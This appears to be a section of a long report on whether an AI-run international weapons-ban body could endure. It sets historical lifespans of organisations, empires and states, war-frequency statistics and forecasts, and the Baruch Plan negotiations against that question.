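The existing institutions most similar to the weapons-ban body are intergovernmental organisations, which have at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Governments founded 561 of them between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Some dissolved, merged or were replaced by a successor, and others showed no activity for ten years. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure understates how long such organisations last because it leaves out the 343 that still existed.

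It is better to follow one group over time. On the eve of the First World War there were 47 intergovernmental organisations. Of these, 31 were still working after 1929, 18 survived the Second World War as well, and 14 still existed in 2015. That works out at an average hazard of about 1.2% a year, but the deaths of international organisations have not been spread evenly:

| Decade | Share of existing organisations that died | Equivalent hazard per year |
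|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 2.0% |

The bad decades include both world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading factor in the deaths of international organizations. So the weapons-ban body would need peace between great powers both to be founded and to survive its early years.

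Young organisations are especially fragile. About 8% of the 561 died within ten years of their founding and about 20% within twenty. The risk of dying falls after about thirty years and levels off at around fifty. This may be because organisations become sturdier as governments adapt to them, or only because the weak ones die first.

Organisations with worldwide membership last longer than regional ones, and European regional bodies have been about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Technical and scientific organisations also tend to survive, whereas security organisations have the highest death rate, at least when replacement by a successor isn't counted as a death. The weapons-ban body would be both global and concerned with security, so its membership suggests a longer life but its purpose suggests a shorter one.

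Major organisations also seem to last longer. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. But when the leading power in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and many of these powers later return, often after reforms. This is less encouraging for a weapons ban than for a trade organisation, which can wait for a large member to come back. A great power that left the ban during the founding period would take its remaining arsenal with it.

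### Organisations that survive without working

An organisation can also stay open but stop doing its job. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. An organisation counted as dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. It counted as a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and their historical ties. About 52% were alive and working, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

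Gray's explanation is that organisations need good staff and the freedom to act without constant interference from member states. CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively well off. As the city became poorer and more violent, the organisation struggled to fill its senior posts. AI staff would solve the staffing problem, but they could not make member states give the secretariat freedom to act.

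Weak trade is an imperfect sign of failure, since it may have causes that no secretariat can fix. The measure also misses organisations that take up a different purpose. West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little on trade. In 1990 it turned to security, and many now regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate category, alongside life, stagnation and decline or death.

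ECOWAS is a success for most purposes. But the claim here is about whether institutions keep their purpose, so a weapons-ban body that turned to something more useful would count as a failure. Hazard rates based on when institutions end therefore understate how often they lose their purposes. In Gray's sample, counting zombies as failures raises the failure share from 10% to 48%.

### States and empires

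Empires have lasted longer than most international organisations. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied about 40 ancient empires and found that their risk of collapse did not depend on their age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and reached the same conclusion. These empires lasted 298 years on average, which corresponds to a constant risk of collapse of about 0.34% a year. At that rate, half should have ended within 207 years and about six should have lasted more than a thousand. The actual median was 210 years, and five lasted more than a thousand, including Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, which each lasted around two thousand.

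By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a premodern state's life and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the pattern appeared both in the researchers' own database of 324 states and in a separate one of 291 polities. The researchers suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that extract wealth may gradually weaken a state. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), one of them, the archaeologist Kohler, says that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society.

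Part of the disagreement may come from what each dataset includes. The database behind the Scheffer study, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), leaves out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. Two of these, Elam and the Venetian Empire, correspond to two of Ciliberti's five longest-lived cases, and leaving out long-lived cases makes old states look more vulnerable. Ciliberti's statistical test is also fairly lenient, because it compares the data with a curve whose average comes from the same data.

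The datasets also differ over what counts as an end. Kemp's counts complete collapses, changes of ruling dynasty and changes of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Ciliberti's treats Rome and Byzantium as one long-lived entity but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Neither records whether a state's purpose survived, which is what the founders of a weapons ban would care about.

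*Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* looks at political systems over the last two centuries. It estimates median lifetimes of 69 years for autocracies and 244 years for full democracies, though the margin of error for democracies is 310 years. Taking the central estimates at face value, all these rates are thousands of times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years:

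| Type of institution | Hazard per year | Half are gone after | How many times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations existing in 1914 | 1.2% | 58 years | 17,000 |
| Autocracies | 1.0% | 69 years | 14,000 |
| Empires, in the set of 168 | 0.34% | 207 years | 4,800 |
| Full democracies | 0.28% | 244 years | 4,100 |

With gaps this large, it hardly matters whether the risk for states is constant or rises for two centuries. A risk that kept falling would make a large difference, because even an institution that starts out fragile can last indefinitely if its risk falls fast enough. International organisations show such a fall only in their first few decades, and none of the studies of states and empires found one.

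### The oldest survivors

The oldest international organisation still working is the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from the peace settlement of 1815. Its purpose, keeping the river open to shipping, has changed little, but control of the commission has changed much more. After the First World War, the victors moved its headquarters from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France, readmitted France, and brought in Belgium, Italy and Britain.

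A sister commission for the Danube, founded in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts, and powers close to those of a sovereign state. In that respect it resembled the weapons-ban body more than almost any other international organisation has. Like the Rhine commission, it provided services that governments could not easily replace, and it survived the First World War. Its independence and usefulness helped it through the war but could not protect it from a lasting shift in power, and it ended in 1939 as Western states lost control of the river to an increasingly powerful Russia.

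Other old organisations kept their general purpose while their work changed. Governments founded the International Telecommunication Union in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The weapons-ban body's work would change in a similar way whenever someone invented a new kind of weapon.

The Catholic Church is far older and has kept much of its core teaching, including a fourth-century creed that Catholics still recite. But in 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to profess whatever religion they think true, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom. Theologians still argue over whether this reversed the older teaching or developed it. The founders of a weapons ban could have the same difficulty judging their own institution, because some people might see a new ruling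 as a faithful application of the ban and others as a betrayal of it. The Church also survived the Reformation without keeping all Western Christians under its authority.

Some institutions will last a long time by luck, so the features that survivors share may not explain their survival. If a thousand bodies each have a 1% chance of ending every year, about seven will still exist after 500 years, even if nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The Danube commission shared many of the features that seem to explain the Rhine commission's survival, but it did not last as long.

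Two thousand years is still far short of the million years claimed. If a constant yearly risk of collapse gives an institution an even chance of lasting two thousand years, that risk would have to be 500 times lower to give it an even chance of lasting a million years.

### Would AI remove the causes?

Forethought responds to this record by arguing that past governments ended for reasons that need not apply to an institution run by AI. The paper discusses four such reasons, without presenting the list as complete: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology or social change, and internal rebellion.

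The reply has to be almost perfectly right to support a million-year institution. Suppose that removing these four causes eliminated 99% of the hazard that empires have faced. The remaining hazard of 0.0034% a year would still end half of all such institutions within about 21,000 years. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, about 99.98% of the hazard would have to be eliminated, so other causes could account for no more than about one in 5,000 endings.

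No historical dataset could show that. Even if historians traced the end of every one of Ciliberti's 168 empires to the four causes, another cause that accounts for one ending in a hundred could easily be missing from the sample by chance. History can show whether each of the four causes mattered, and whether AI would really deal with it.

### Foreign intervention

The evidence is strongest for war as a cause. Many international organisations ceased to exist during the world wars. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model of agrarian states in the Old World. In the simulation, about 70% of states were annexed by other states, and the rest collapsed from within.

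Outsiders can also end a policy without conquering anyone. One of Forethought's examples is Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated, but whose government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A worldwide ban would face no such threat from outsiders.

But world unity would remove this cause, and AI would matter only by helping to create or maintain that unity. Until the world is united, the weapons-ban body would be as exposed to war between its members as earlier organisations were. In the model, however, the largest states had few rivals able to invade them, yet they did not last correspondingly longer, because all of them eventually collapsed from within. If that is true of real states, a world government run by people would still be likely to fall even though it had no foreign enemies.

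### Ageing and succession

When a leader dies, their successor may have different goals. According to Forethought, Bryan Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In a 2005 summary on Econlib, Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states. To last, they need successors who believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, these states must expose possible successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would escape this dilemma, and one run by AI might not need successors.

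Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He called this estimate a guess and warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. A weapons-ban body would be such a government, so its founders would have to weigh that risk against the catastrophes it would prevent.

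Some evidence suggests that ageing matters less than Caplan's argument implies. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites as forthcoming, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes joint work on Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911, which found that their reigns ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. If old age had ended most reigns, the rate should have risen with time on the throne. In Rome, 43 of 69 emperors died violently, according to a count cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*.

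Still, Sandberg estimates how long one person keeps power, while Caplan is concerned with what happens to a regime's aims when someone else takes over. A small average gain can also hide large differences between dictators. If nine dictators in ten fell to coups and gained nothing from an end to ageing, while the tenth gained forty years, the average gain would be four years. Stalin and Mao, whose deaths are central to Caplan's case, both held power until they died of natural causes.

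The Soviet Union and China did change direction after Stalin and Mao died, though the explanation is open to dispute. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) challenges the conventional account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power but does not deny that both were more reform-minded than Stalin and Mao.

Sandberg's figure also reflects a world in which coups are common. If loyal AI made coups impossible, ageing would become one of the few remaining ways for a dictator to lose power, and ending ageing would add much more than four years to a dictator's rule. The effect of removing one cause therefore depends on which others remain. AI could deal with literal ageing, but replacing one generation of AI systems with another would still be a kind of succession.

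### New technology

New technology can change which values help a group succeed. Forethought's example is agriculture, which led larger groups to live close together and favoured hierarchy over equality. The paper argues that such changes would stop once people had invented all the major technologies. Even before then, a dominant institution with loyal AI could hardly lose to a weaker group just because a new invention suited that group's values.

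This is a good reply to the case of agriculture, where much of the change came from competition between groups. The printing press is a harder case because it helped spread Protestantism by changing which ideas reached people, so superior strength alone would not have protected the Church's teaching. A dominant AI-run body could ignore the public's beliefs, but only if new ideas did not also change the goals of its AI systems.

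Nearly half of the 218 international organisations that have ended merged with another body or gave way to a successor. Technical organisations often ended this way in peacetime, apparently because governments found it easier to start again than to reform them. A dominant weapons-ban body would last longer because its members could not replace it without its consent, but this would also stop anyone from replacing it with a better one if its rules became badly outdated.

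### Revolt

The most direct of Forethought's four replies is that a body with AI forces and overwhelming strength would have little to fear from rebels, provided the AI systems stay loyal.

Loyal forces would also guard against the kind of internal collapse seen in the simulation of agrarian states, where the population grows until the positions open to the elite are full. Disappointed elites could still cause trouble under an AI-run body, but they could not win over its army.

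However, past revolts may be weak evidence about whether institutions keep their purpose. Rome went through dozens of violent changes of emperor, and the empire usually outlived them. A revolt can replace a ruler but leave an institution doing much the same work, and an institution like ECOWAS can change its main work without a revolt. Preventing rebellion therefore protects a government more than it protects the government's purpose.

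### Causes missing from the list

One possible addition is the growing burden of running a large institution. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits one model to the territory of 14 empires. Territory grows at an annual rate of *r*(1 − e^(α*t*)), where *t* is the number of years since the peak (negative before it) and the exponential term represents the burden of administration and coordination. This term is below 1 before the peak, so the empire expands, and rises above 1 afterwards, so the empire shrinks at an accelerating rate.

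For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year. The researchers compare this with the Colonial Service, which expanded from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. If an AI-run body faced a burden growing that quickly, making administration a thousand times more efficient would delay the problem by only about a century.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The model assumes decline, since any positive α eventually makes an empire shrink, and the researchers chose empires that had already lost most of their territory. The curve also fits Nazi Germany, which foreign armies destroyed, so a good fit does not show that the cause was internal. The researchers smoothed out some sudden losses as probable quirks of the records, including a 90% fall in Portuguese territory between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822.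 The burden in the model grows with time alone, whereas a body with a narrow task on one planet might be able to keep its administration about the same size.

Neglect is better documented. Of the 218 dead international organisations, 48 faded away, and many of the organisations Gray calls zombies still meet without making progress. Governments stop paying, send junior officials or lose interest. A young institution would depend on governments' attention until it became dominant and had its own income and staff, and its founders could lose interest before then.

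No past institution had AI staff or ruled a world without outside rivals, so none of these rates applies directly to the weapons-ban body. Someone could accept all of them and still think AI might make a fundamental difference. Suppose they give an 80% chance that an AI-run body would fail as often as empires have, and a 20% chance that almost nothing could end it once it was dominant. They should then put its chance of lasting a million years at nearly 20%, because the first possibility adds practically nothing over so long a time. The historical record is a reason to ask for strong evidence before assigning a probability as high as 20%, but that evidence would have to come mostly from what people learn about AI.

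## War statistics and forecasts: how likely great-power peace is

A war could end an AI-run body before it became dominant, while its founders still had their own armies, even if almost nothing could end it afterward. Since the Korean War ended in 1953, no two great powers have fought a direct war. Scholars disagree about whether this peace is a lasting change or a run of luck. The answer affects how many more years of peace the founders of the weapons-ban body could count on.

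### Is the long peace more than luck?

The best-known case for a decline in war is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker. In one test, Pinker used the political scientist Jack Levy's list of great-power wars since 1495 to work out the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945. He then calculated the chance that, at that rate, the next 65 years would contain only one, the marginal case of Korea. The chance was one in a thousand, according to a passage that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, quoted in an interview with Pinker's critic Bear Braumoeller. A chance that small implies an old rate of about nine such wars per 65 years.

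In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked instead whether the same peace could have occurred without any change in the process that produces wars. He used records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted a war as "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, whoever fought it. This definition could therefore include a war between two middling powers but exclude a brief clash between two great powers.

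There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) kept the start years of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole set, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. War sizes vary so much that long calm periods and very violent ones can both occur by chance.

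Clauset then estimated that the post-war pace of large wars would have to continue for at least another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, the time needed would have been only a few decades shorter. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten it somewhat.

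The rate of large wars halved after 1939, but the test cannot show whether the underlying risk fell or the drop was due to chance. A halving of the risk would matter a great deal to the founders of a weapons ban. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but argues that a dramatic change would have shown up in the data.

Braumoeller, a political scientist, wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in reply to Pinker, who often measured war by deaths per head of population. As National Geographic explained, Braumoeller wanted to know how willing states were to fight when they had the opportunity. He therefore divided the number of uses of force between states since the early 19th century by the number of pairs of states that could realistically have fought each other. An early version included every use of force. When Pinker objected that many of these could never have grown into wars, Braumoeller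 kept only the cases in which the other side fought back.

Braumoeller looked for lasting changes in war by measuring how the data changed at each possible turning point and comparing that with the changes in thousands of random reshufflings of the same data. He found no general decline in war over two centuries, but the rate at which states started fighting fell by more than half at the end of the Cold War. He found no change in how readily wars grow. A war that has killed 10,000 people seems about as likely to go on to kill 100,000 as one was in the 19th century. The founders of an AI institution therefore could not assume that a skirmish between two members would stay small.

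Braumoeller estimated a 2% annual chance of a "systemic" war, one that involves most of the great powers, because such wars have occurred about once every fifty years. At that rate, the chance of seven decades without one is 0.98^70, or 24.3%. Ruling out a constant 2% annual chance would take about 150 years without such a war.

Pinker got one in a thousand and Braumoeller one in four from the same list of wars. Braumoeller explained the difference by saying that Pinker had counted wars involving a single great power. That fits some of Pinker's other figures, but the one-in-a-thousand figure concerns wars between great powers. The two results are compatible in any case. Wars with great powers on opposite sides used to be frequent and have become much rarer, as Braumoeller agreed, partly because most of the great powers since 1945 have been allies. Systemic wars were always so rare that seventy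 years without one is weak evidence that they have become less likely.

Pinker's count is more relevant to the weapons-ban body, because a war between any two founders could wreck the project even if no other country joined. But his probability is probably too small. People noticed the long peace before they tested whether it was unusual, and the calmest stretch in any long record will look unlikely if one calculates the probability of that stretch alone. Clauset's method avoids this problem by counting a calm stretch anywhere in each simulated history.

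*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each of which killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Cirillo and Taleb counted civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and did not treat great-power wars separately. Old death tolls are very uncertain, with estimates for one rebellion in eighth-century China running from 8 million to 36 million. They therefore checked that their results held when they varied the figures or removed some of the conflicts.

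On average, 93 years passed between conflicts that killed at least 5 million people, and 133 years between those that killed at least 10 million. The gaps were very uneven, so sixty years without such a conflict is unremarkable. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data neither support nor rule out a lasting change. They also estimated that the true average death toll of large conflicts is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the worst conflicts are so rare that most samples contain too few of them.

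### What might be keeping the peace

Counting wars cannot show whether the peace would survive the arrival of AGI. That depends on what has caused it.

Nuclear weapons are the most plausible cause of the peace between great powers, because they could make a war between two nuclear powers ruinous for both. They do not prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. If James Fearon is right that AGI would leave nuclear powers just as vulnerable to one another, this cause of peace should last. But if the founders of a new international body agreed to a ban that covered nuclear weapons, they would give up this deterrent before the body was strong enough to keep the peace itself. The risk of war might therefore be higher during the founding period than in the decades before it.

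Trade makes war more expensive because fighting cuts each side off from customers and suppliers. In 2003 the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving from very low to very high economic interdependence reduces the risk of a deadly dispute between two countries by about a third. But *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeats a later analysis using wars instead of lesser disputes, and finds no clear effect. Wars are rare enough that such a test could miss a moderate benefit. Still, world trade was at a record high just before the First World War, so trade alone seems unlikely to have kept the peace.

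Democracies have very rarely fought one another. This probably helps to explain the peace within western Europe, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war. It also offers little reassurance about China and Russia today.

American predominance may have discouraged challengers after the Soviet Union collapsed. The timing fits the drop in fighting that Braumoeller found, which made him suspect that the international order (the rules and alliances that groups of states accept) matters more than general human progress. But predominance does not explain the previous four decades, when the great powers mostly avoided fighting each other even though the United States had a rival superpower. If predominance does matter, it may not last long enough to help. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters for the Atlantic Council,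 an American think tank. Only 7% expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China to be. About nine in ten expected the two to compete for supremacy.

### Forecasts of war

In the same survey, from November and December 2025, more than 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years. Of those, 43% thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Seas, and 25% chose Eastern Europe. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

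The Nation Thailand's *Global flashpoints* (2026) describes a survey of more than 300 American foreign-policy experts. They saw a medium likelihood of a Taiwan crisis that drew in the United States in 2026, and the same likelihood of armed clashes between Russia and a NATO member that year.

In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people between February and April 2026, 36% expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within a year, and 76% within seven years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, 2026). Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that large-scale war had risen 16 places since 2024 in the ranking of how soon risks might arrive, more than any other risk. But a large-scale war need not be between great powers, and the UN report says that its rankings measure perceptions.

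These percentages are the shares of experts who expect a war, not the probability of one. If every expert raised their estimate of the chance of a world war from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would go from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that state a probability are more useful for calculations.

The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, put the probability for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) at 9% in December 2024, with 433 forecasters, and at 15% by November 2025, with 575. Because the probability rose while the time left before the deadline shrank, the implied annual risk roughly doubled, from about 0.9% to about 1.8%.

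In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasts put the chance of a war between the United States and Russia before 2050 at 9%, or about 0.4% a year, and the chance of a war between China and India by 2035 at 12%, or about 1.4% a year. Both forecasts appeared beside a related question by the user havlickova.blanka (2021).

Adding the American risks gives about 2.2% a year, close to Braumoeller's 2%. The match is partly a coincidence, because Metaculus would count a war between two powers even if it never became systemic. The sum also overstates the risk if one war would draw in all three countries. Counting India as a great power would raise the figure, perhaps above 3%. These forecasters have no long record of predicting great-power wars, because none have occurred while they have been forecasting, but their estimates reflect current tensions as well as past wars.

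### Would a race to AGI make war likelier?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways in which a race to AGI could raise the risk of war. Armies that automate more of their decisions leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some states, particularly weaker ones that are losing ground, might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

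Secret cyberattacks could make rivals more likely to misjudge each other's strength, because one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

The danger most specific to AGI is preventive attack, which the ten-period bargaining model illustrates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists preventive war among the risks of racing.

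Nuclear deterrence might not prevent an attack on an American superintelligence project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that an adversary might try a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, betting that the United States would not risk losing a major city by starting an all-out war in response. The adversary might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity.

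Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. So the reasons for doubt would weaken as AGI approached, which is probably when states would be negotiating over the weapons-ban body.

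An AI race could make war over Taiwan more likely, even if nobody attacks a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which would give both sides another reason to fight over it. Its disputed status is already the trigger for war that the Atlantic Council's respondents mentioned most often.

AGI could also help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might reduce scarcity, help monitor arms-control agreements, make leaders less prone to misjudgement and let states make binding promises. But many of these benefits would come only once AGI existed and states trusted it, whereas the fear that a rival will build it first comes earlier.

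In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: making facilities hard to destroy, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive to rivals, for example through openness or shared technology. Threats work badly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hiding facilities makes them harder to attack, but it would also make rivals more suspicious and hinder the inspections that a weapons ban needs. Openness and sharing therefore look like the better choice for states that hope to found a common institution.

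How much this adds to the risk depends partly on whether there is a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

For illustration, suppose the normal risk of war is 2% a year, and a race triples it for five years of a 25-year founding period. The chance of peace throughout the period falls from 60% to 49%. If the normal risk is 0.5%, the chance of peace falls only from 88% to 84%.

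### How long peace has to last

If the chance of war in any year is a constant *p*, the chance that peace lasts *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 0.5%, peace has an 88% chance of lasting 25 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The objection about peace is therefore much stronger against versions of the weapons-ban body that need peace for many centuries than against versions that need it for a few decades.

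If the body becomes dominant after 25 years, the great powers have to stay at peace only for those 25 years, because after that the body will prevent them from fighting a major war. If it never becomes dominant, and only inspects laboratories and reports what it finds, it depends on peace between them for as long as it exists.

The same calculation with rates from the studies gives a wide range of answers:

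| Kind of war and source of the rate | Risk per year | Peace for 5 years | Peace for 25 years | Peace for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.5% | 98% | 88% | 0.7% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War, one every 161 years (Clauset) | 0.6% | 97% | 86% | 0.2% |
| War between great powers, one since 1945 (Korea) | 1.2% | 94% | 73% | 4 in a million |
| Systemic war (Braumoeller) | 2% | 90% | 60% | 2 in a billion |
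| War between great powers, rate implied by Pinker's figure for 1495–1945 | about 14% | about 50% | 3% | effectively zero |

In every row except the last, 25 years of peace is more likely than not. The last row describes a world without nuclear weapons, in which great powers often fought each other. It is probably far too pessimistic for today, but it shows what the founders would risk if they gave up their nuclear weapons and went back to behaving as their predecessors had.

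Peace is much more likely to last until the body is dominant if the founders move quickly. For a 90% chance of this, they would have about 21 years if the risk of war were 0.5% a year, but only about five if it were 2%. But in the bargaining models, disarmament works better in many small steps, so the founders would have to weigh the risk of war during a slow transition against the risk of disarming too fast.

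A body that never becomes dominant faces much worse odds. The annual risk of a war as deadly as the Second World War would have to be about 9,000 times lower than Clauset's estimate to give an even chance of avoiding such a war for a million years.

The weapons-ban body might survive a war. About six in ten of the international organisations that existed at the start of each world war survived it. If the body had the same chance in each war, a 0.5% annual risk of war would mean a 0.2% annual risk of collapse, and the body would have about a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But it might survive only as an office with no influence, after its members had used the weapons it was meant to ban.

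The assumption that wars start at a constant rate may itself be wrong. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, so very long gaps are more common than they would be at a constant rate. If great-power wars followed the same pattern, the risk of one would fall as peace continued.

In one simple version of this pattern, the chance of another *T* years of peace after *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *T*). With 73 years of peace since the Korean War, the chance of another 25 is 74%, close to the figure in the table for the rate since 1945. The chance of another 1,000 is about 7%, which is much higher than four in a million but still low. The choice of pattern therefore barely affects the forecast for the founding period but greatly changes the one for a thousand years.

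### Peace is not yet agreement

All these figures concern the absence of war, but the great powers would also have to give up the means of resisting the institution in order to found it. If nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, a long peace mainly shows that each side fears the other's weapons, and is weak evidence that either would hand over its own.

Since 1945, the great powers have never given a common body enough force to overpower them. By Braumoeller's kind of reasoning, this rules out only a fairly high chance of such an agreement, above about 3.6% a year. It gives no reason to think the chance is anywhere near that high.

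Opinion about existing institutions isn't encouraging either. Xinhua reports that respondents to the UN survey ranked 28 global risks by how well prepared the multilateral system was for them. AI and other frontier technologies came 24th, and the concentration of power through technology 22nd. Governments could in principle respond to this lack of preparation by founding a new body, but so far they haven't given existing ones what they would need for much easier tasks.

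Suppose that in each year of peace, the great powers have a 0.1% chance of agreeing to found the body and a 2% chance of going to war and losing the opportunity for good. The chance that agreement comes first is 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5%. The founders then need 25 more years of peace, which has about a 60% chance if the annual risk of war stays at 2%. The overall chance of reaching dominance is therefore at most about 3%.

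| Chance of agreement per year | Risk of war per year | Chance of agreeing first and then keeping the peace for 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 59% |

Cutting the risk of war to a quarter helps about as much here as raising the chance of agreement tenfold, because a longer peace gives the powers more time both to agree and to finish founding the institution. But peace helps only if there is some chance of agreement.

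The calculation treats the two risks as independent, but they probably aren't. Powers that could agree on such a body would presumably be on better terms than usual, so the risk of war while they founded it might be below the historical average, at least until disarmament gave one of them an advantage from striking first. A limited war might also frighten the survivors into an agreement they had refused before, in which case the figures in the table are too low.

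## Diplomatic cases: what great powers have agreed to share

The chances of agreement in those calculations were only illustrative, but past negotiations give some idea of what great powers will accept. Since the 1940s, governments have discussed common control of atomic energy, armed forces, communications satellites and, most recently, advanced AI. We can compare these four cases by asking who already held the technology, what power they were to hand over, who kept a veto, how anyone would check compliance, and what happened.

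The standard for these diplomatic cases is the power condition, the third part of the claim by Finnveden and colleagues: most of the world's powers agree to found the institution and arm it against any challenger.

### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. The authority would also license and inspect safer atomic work, such as research with small reactors.

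Much of this came from a report that a group of American consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written a few months earlier. They doubted that inspection alone could work, because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. If no one but the authority could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else had one. The consultants also wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great lead and would alert everyone else.

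Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, so that the United States rather than the Soviet Union would take the first risk. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. International controls could come later, and the veto would stay.

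The Soviet government also expected the United States and its supporters to outvote it in the new authority, with good reason, since ten of the commission's twelve members sided with Washington. It regarded foreign ownership of Soviet mines and factories as interference in its economy. Late in 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no country should be able to veto the inspectors' daily work, but the Soviet government never agreed to give up the veto over punishment.

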